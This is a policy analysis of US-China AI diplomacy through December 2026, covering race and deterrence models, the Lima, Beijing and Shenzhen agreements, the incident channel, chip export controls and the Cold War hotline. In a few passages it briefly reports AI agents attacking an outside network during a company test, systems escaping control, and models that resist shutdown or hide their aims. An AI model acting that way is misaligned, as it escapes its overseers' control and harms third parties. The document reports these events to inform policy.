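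*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for a mutual pause to be stable. The chance has to exceed 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, but only 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad. One reader objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way, since someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing could see a pause as a death sentence.

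*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be much worse than losing. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and assumes that a pause removes it. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. When the rivals are unequal, the leader can pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

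Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence is mostly Western, including open letters and American polls, and some of it is out of date. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked when he returned to office.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies less on trust. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now head of AI at Meta. They expect countries to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, perhaps by spoiling a training run through a covert cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or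 MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In the two-country example, the threat of sabotage would reduce a lone fast country's chance of winning. If that chance fell from 90 per cent to below about 68 per cent, going fast against a careful rival would no longer be in its interest, even at e = 1. Deterrence can also work on a government that doesn't believe in loss of control, but the threat has to be stronger. The sceptic in the earlier case would keep going fast until sabotage had reduced its chance of winning to even.

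Officials may fear a rival more than they fear AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* measures enmity between competitors with a number, e, that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a competitor considers a rival's victory as bad as catastrophe. Someone who literally preferred catastrophe would have an e above 1, which the model leaves out.

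But a country can deter only the projects it can detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal allows. Satellites can spot a data centre but not an improved algorithm running inside it. A government with poor information might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

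It might also lack the nerve to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Rendall and colleagues cite Wildeford and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Two of them had already warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if companies learn to protect their projects from cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

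Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that powerful countries will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is better to turn that temptation into a stable system with agreed limits. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative is peaceful competition, but it is less convincing against proposals to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare defences against an adversary's AI, whichever country leads. In the race model, a country that could withstand a rival's victory would have a lower e, and could lower it without the rival's consent.

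### Governments are not single players

All these models that deal with countries treat each country as a single player with one set of aims. But Trump, Anthropic and the governor of California would each give a different value for e, and so would the State Council, DeepSeek and the Cyberspace Administration. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, concedes that the real race may include private companies and smaller countries. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians play "nested games" at home. An American president faces a four-year election cycle and might reject a pause that would benefit the country over twenty years.

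Counting companies instead of countries as the rivals can change whether caution is in their interest. In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* where nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams with an enmity (e) of 0.5 choose complete safety, but five teams with the same e accept a 60 per cent risk of disaster. OpenAI may dislike losing to Anthropic nearly as much as losing to DeepSeek, in which case an understanding between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the pressure to take risks in place.

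Companies also influence what their governments believe. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is visibly racing to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying behind the American story of a race comes from the technology industry, which benefits from lighter rules. They fear the story could become self-fulfilling if it persuades Beijing that it has to race. This is a real danger in the middle range of the example, where a country that would be careful alongside a careful rival goes fast if it expects its rival to.

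A government may also be sincere but unable to deliver. Suppose that e is 0.4 and Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington wants to be careful but, if it does, only a 30 per cent chance that it can make its companies comply. The chance of American caution is then 24 per cent, just below the 27 per cent that Beijing needs, so China goes fast. If Congress gave federal testers the power to block a release, and Beijing's estimate of compliance rose to 50 per cent, the chance of American caution would be 40 per cent and China would do better to be careful. An American law could thus change China's best choice even if the two governments felt no differently about each other.

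## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had reached two agreements on AI that both governments had published. In November 2024 they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American officials have described other understandings, including a broad one on military AI, that do not appear in China's accounts of the same meetings.

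### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the planning agency, the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries.

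The two sides issued no joint statement, and American officials had said beforehand that they were not seeking joint results. According to the White House, the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

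In March of that year, China co-sponsored an American resolution at the United Nations on safe AI. In July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both were non-binding and left out military uses.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also affirmed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Washington had already adopted the nuclear rule as policy in 2022, so what was new was China's agreement. Both governments included the pledge in their accounts of the meeting.

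The pledge does not define control and includes no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the final decision. An AI system might analyse satellite data and warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. If the president ordered a strike in response, a person would have made the decision, but would have relied almost entirely on the machine. Neither government promised to keep AI out of early-warning systems or to limit how much its leaders depend on it.

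### Beijing, May 2026

AI was a minor part of US-China relations during Trump's first year back in office. According to the Chinese account of his October 2025 meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with online fraud and infectious disease.

Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with the two presidents' agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and both governments have since grouped most of their cooperation under that phrase. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* presents more cautious views from specialists, who considered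 the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim about AI when he described a protocol to keep AI models from "nonstate actors". If taken literally, this would be a very large concession from China, because Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of any sufficiently dangerous model. Neither government mentioned such a protocol in its September announcements on AI, so Bessent may have been describing an aim rather than a settled agreement.

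In July Reuters reported that the governments were planning an official AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. If the Chinese government believes this, it has some reason to wait for a better offer.

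### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trade officials did much of the preparation. On 20 September He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. The Chinese report of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, and its only sentence on AI gives no details. Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

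American officials announced their plans for the channel before the presidents met. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both lists. The full Chinese list is in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

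| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
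| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Choice of term | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name, the two versions are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments probably count the New York talks as the first. The versions also differ on timing, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one.

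Only the White House has claimed that the two sides agreed on the term "super intelligence". In its ordinary sense, the term would not cover accidents with existing coding agents, though the White House clearly does not intend to exclude them. But the two governments have not signed a common text, so each could rely on its own version in a dispute.

The agreement requires little of either government. Each must talk and help set up a channel, but neither promised to test models, share results or slow AI development. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability outlast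 the two leaders' friendship.

The Chinese announcement also says, outside the numbered list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This pledge does not mention AI, but the memorandum could be useful in an AI emergency. If a Chinese naval drone malfunctioned and rammed an American ship, officers would need to explain within minutes what had happened, and a military line would probably be quicker than one designed for technology officials.

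In Washington, Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). When he described the dialogue to Trump, he spoke of guarding together against misuse and malicious use but did not mention AI escaping control. Trump said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

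### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Such an exchange would be the two governments' first practical work together on loss of control, but it was an American expectation, and China had not listed those subjects.

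Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. It was their third meeting of the year. The three public accounts of what they agreed on AI overlap very little.

Trump's account is the vaguest. He told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so the phrase could cover anything from a ban on autonomous nuclear launch to a promise to keep talking. In September, he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

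The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said competition between the countries would not affect it.

He worded the agreement in several ways in the same interview. He first said that it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without a person involved. Under the broadest version, a ship's guns could not automatically shoot down an incoming missile, which naval defences have done for decades. The narrower versions are more plausible, but they leave open whether a strike by a single drone counts as major.

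"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons used. An officer who launches a hundred drones and lets them choose their own targets is involved in the attack, and so is one who has five seconds to approve a target that software has picked. Bessent's agreement would cover many more weapons than the Lima pledge but might demand less of the people using them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

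The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, by the state news agency Xinhua (edited by Xiong, 2026), does not mention the guardrails, the military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. In its one sentence on AI risk, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua was evidently willing to use Trump's term when reporting his words, but it used "AI" when reporting Xi's.

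Bessent may still be right despite these omissions, because Xinhua's account is short and China had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But the account does report that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Beijing could have mentioned an agreement on military AI in the same way. Until it does, the rest of the world has only Bessent's recollection of the agreement, and Chinese officers have no published commitment from their government beyond the one on nuclear weapons and the general promise of prudence.

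### Did the dialogue meet, and does the channel work?

There is no public evidence that the November session took place separately from the leaders' meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention a session, and neither does the report of Bessent's interview after he returned. Neither government has published a list of participants.

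Officials may have met privately, or the session may have been delayed. They may also have counted the summit as the next exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. The two presidents did not get as far as defining "minimum," so their conversation would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, who could compare how each country tests a model for deception or how it responds when an agent leaves its test environment.

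The two governments agreed in September to establish the incident channel, and in November Bessent still described it as something they were establishing. Neither has announced that it is open. EconoTimes reported that they have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after receiving a warning. It also discussed an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

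The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the missing details matter. OpenAI's agents did not target China, so Washington would have had no reason to call if the threshold were deaths or damage inside the other country. If the threshold were any AI system attacking an outside network without instructions, Washington should have called as soon as it knew. That threshold would also cover an accident at a Chinese laboratory, which Beijing might prefer to keep quiet.

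Trump and Xi's next opportunity to agree on AI will be the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on United States-China Relations, expects them to meet there for the fourth time this year. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview suggests that the two sides will need to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce in Miami. By 5 December neither government had publicly promised a result on AI. Even a short joint announcement naming the offices at each end of the channel would be more useful than another general statement about human control.

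### Loss of control and military use

The agreements and claims since 2024 deal with different dangers, and only some of them have support from both governments.

| Commitment or claim | Danger | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Military use | Both governments |
| Prudent development of military AI (2024) | Military use | Both governments |
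| Protocol against access by nonstate actors (May 2026) | Misuse | Bessent |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Unspecified | Both governments |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Unspecified | Both governments |
| Exchange of methods for testing models (November 2026) | Could include loss of control | Bessent, as an expectation |
| Minimum guardrails (November 2026) | Undefined | Trump |
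| People involved in major military operations (November 2026) | Military use | Bessent |
| Coordination to keep AI under human control (November 2026) | Loss of control | Xi, as a proposal |

The clearest commitment both governments have made concerns nuclear weapons. Neither has made a specific commitment to the other about loss of control. The dialogue and the channel could cover it, since a model that resists shutdown is both a risk and an incident in the ordinary sense of those words. But both governments could also fulfil what they wrote in September by discussing only deepfakes and hackers.

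The military and civilian promises both mention human control, which makes them sound more alike than they are. A rule that an officer must approve a strike limits how an army uses AI, but it does not stop a company from training a model that hides its aims or from letting thousands of agents do its research with little supervision. The military rule would still reduce the damage if a system escaped control, because a system that cannot fire missiles by itself is less dangerous. It would not have helped prevent the events of July, which took place inside a company's test.

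Xi's sentence in Shenzhen comes closest to addressing loss of control. It goes further than his remarks in September, when he spoke of misuse, and it matches what he had told the Shanghai conference in July. Bessent's hope of keeping human judgement in command of AI is similar. If both men mean it, their officials have an obvious subject for the dialogue. But Xi's words are an appeal for coordination. He also may not have meant only runaway systems, because the Chinese phrase for "security risks" probably contains the ambiguous word *anquan*.

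This record shows each government that the other is willing to talk, which is somewhat useful. But it doesn't show whether the other country is developing AI carefully, or what its laboratories are building and how fast, which a government would need to know to judge whether restraint is safe.

### The wider diplomacy

The two governments disagree more about global rules than about talking to each other. China has argued since Geneva for the United Nations to lead, and has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a few days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. Asia Times reports that Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the 2026 conference. The organization lets China offer poorer countries technology and a say in the rules,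 so it is useful to Beijing even if the United States doesn't join.

In September 2025, a Trump administration official told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) and warned that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

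That position is compatible with the September agreement, because neither a dialogue nor a telephone line involves regulation. It is harder to reconcile with guardrails, unless Trump means limits that the two presidents accept for their own countries, with no outside body to enforce them. A bilateral deal may therefore be the most that Washington will consider for now. Such a deal would leave out everyone else, including countries whose networks a runaway system might reach first.

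Britain is trying to bring both powers into a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

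The G20 suits the purpose because the United States and China both belong to it and it has far fewer members than the United Nations. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text. The principle of human control should be easy to accept, since Xi and Bessent have both endorsed versions of it. Independent checks will be much harder, because Trump has so far relied on voluntary arrangements for such checks at home. Disclosure may also be difficult, because the compact would have Washington and Beijing tell other governments about their AI accidents, and they have not yet settled which ones to report to each other.

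## Do chip controls and mutual distrust rule out further agreement?

On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned. Chip controls evidently don't stop the two governments from meeting, but the controls could limit what they agree on, because Washington considers its lead in computing power essential to its security, while Beijing considers the controls an attempt to hold China back.

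### How the controls work

American exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send an advanced AI chip to China. BIS scores a chip mainly by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023, any AI chip for data centres that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence, and so have some with lower scores.

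BIS used to presume that it would refuse these licences. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and exchange data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's rival MI325X, which scores about 20,900, qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not.

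The exporter also cannot send China more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped for use in the United States, and the exports must not delay American orders. The buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. Bringing the chips through the country also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

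Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS confirmed on 31 May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a locally owned data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and sell computing time to a laboratory in Beijing.

The rule of 16 November is meant to end this. Exporters now need licences to supply overseas data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The data centres must identify their end users. Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because Commerce considers these countries likely routes for smuggling. Companies with pending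 or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain these licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

### Few H200s reach China

Both governments have restricted the H200. Trump said after meeting Xi in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026.

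By late August Beijing was issuing its own import licences, also case by case, and the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Washington had allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about 1 per cent of the combined capital investment of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in roughly the same period. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. Three days later Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, as AsiaOne reported, and said the H200 was still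 the best chip they could buy under licence.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers, including Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, say the controls have left them short of computing power. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

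The effect on the models looks smaller. After four years of controls, the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

Chinese companies have also had ways around the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Other companies rented chips abroad. If the November rule works and the gap widens in 2027, that will suggest rented chips had helped Chinese companies keep up.

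The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. Zhipu already serves one of its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but serving a model is generally easier than training one. As Chinese chips improve, the controls will do less to slow China down, and Washington will have less to offer Beijing by relaxing them.

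### Do the controls buy time for safety?

A country that is far ahead can test its models for longer without losing first place. This is Amodei's main reason for wanting tighter chip controls, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, since the leader in that model takes more precautions as its lead grows. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, favored the same policy for national security reasons. He said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, but he didn't propose using that lead to take more precautions.

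The events of 2026 give this argument only limited support. A lead of three months is much shorter than the delay Amodei would like, and American companies used little of it to slow down. Bessent calls the lead itself the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The controls can make it easier for companies to be cautious, but a law or an agreement would probably be needed to make them do so.

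### Do they make safety talks look like containment?

The opposing argument is that Beijing will not trust safety proposals from a government trying to hold back Chinese industry. The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which could not work without China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, says China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

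American documents give Chinese officials some grounds for this view. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that its purpose was to keep China from modernising its military in threatening ways. The January 2026 rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and the one issued in November aims to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. That would include a Chinese company working only on medicine.

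Washington reasonably replies that a general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army. The Cairo Review described China's leading developers as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. But an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Outsiders can't easily check either account.

Beijing also objects to Washington's control over trade between other countries. Under the November rule, Washington can decide whether a Singaporean company may rent computers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). A Malaysian official might well share his objection, even though the chips are American technology.

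The controls did not stop the two governments from talking about AI in the autumn of 2026, even amid new disputes. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Bessent and He Lifeng still discussed AI in New York on 20 September, and within another week the governments announced their dialogue and incident channel. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Beijing opposed the order, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

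The day after the November rule, China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

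These events show that meetings can continue despite new controls, but the controls may still have done damage. Beijing's account of Shenzhen omitted the AI agreements that Americans described, perhaps to show displeasure or perhaps because Beijing cared more about trade.

Talks may also have weakened the controls. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

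### Copying, smuggling and hacking

The accusation of copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In a 2026 joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and made copying the core of their strategy.

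Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's first release in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, and the mistake doesn't disprove the general charge. But the agencies published little evidence for what they said Beijing knew, and the mistake makes it harder to take their word for it.

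Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models. The two cases are not fully comparable, because developers of open-weight models generally allow others to build on them, while the leading American companies forbid using their models' answers to train competitors. But American developers have also taken other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

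In its statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. Chen thinks distillation itself could come up at later meetings.

Chip smuggling makes Washington doubt that China would keep to limits on computing power. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. From Beijing's point of view, smugglers are breaking an American law that China has never accepted, so smuggling is weak evidence that China would break a promise it had made.

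Hacking poses a more direct problem for the incident channel. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A month earlier, China's state security ministry had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's networks, a call saying it had escaped by accident might sound like an excuse, so the caller would need to offer evidence the other side could check.

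### Taiwan and trade

Disputes unrelated to AI can also halt talks. In July 2024 China suspended discussions with the United States on arms control and nuclear proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The two countries had held their first such round in years only eight months earlier. China had also cut off several military and climate talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Washington likewise postponed its secretary of state's trip to Beijing in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

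China regards arms sales to Taiwan as interference in its internal affairs, and suspending talks is a much less dangerous protest than military action. But suspending nuclear talks over a dispute halts them just when they may be most useful. Biden and Xi still agreed on human control of nuclear decisions four months after the 2024 suspension.

AI makes Taiwan even more important, because TSMC manufactures most of the world's best AI chips there. The Cairo Review warned that Beijing might act against the island if it believed that American companies were close to building AGI with TSMC's chips. This is speculative, and a war would do China enormous harm, but the danger would grow if Beijing came to share the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

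A breakdown in trade relations is a nearer threat to the AI dialogue. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the officials who negotiate tariffs have also handled much of the AI diplomacy. This overlap helps while trade relations are good, because Bessent and He can settle both subjects in one meeting. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too.

### The hotline of 1963

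The Cold War shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger while restricting each other's technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Two days later, partly because ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

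The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to create a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It carried written messages by teleprinter rather than voice calls, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering.

The engineers also had to protect the messages without revealing to either rival how the other encrypted its most sensitive communications. They used a commercial Norwegian machine that combined each message with a tape of random characters, which the operators used only once. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other's capital.

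The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention. In 1971 the two governments also promised to warn each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

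Throughout these years the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and both sides kept building missiles. Technology controls and a crisis line are therefore compatible. The two countries didn't need to trust each other's aims, only to agree that an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues similarly that the AI incident channel requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to establish strategic trust first.

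The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to a war that both understood, whereas the worst AI incident of 2026 began inside an American company and killed nobody. Their governments also owned the weapons, while Washington and Beijing would depend on companies to tell them about an escaped agent, and the companies might not notice it. Johnson's message about the aircraft gave away no technical secrets, but a useful warning about AI might have to explain what the system could do and how it got out, which a rival could learn from.

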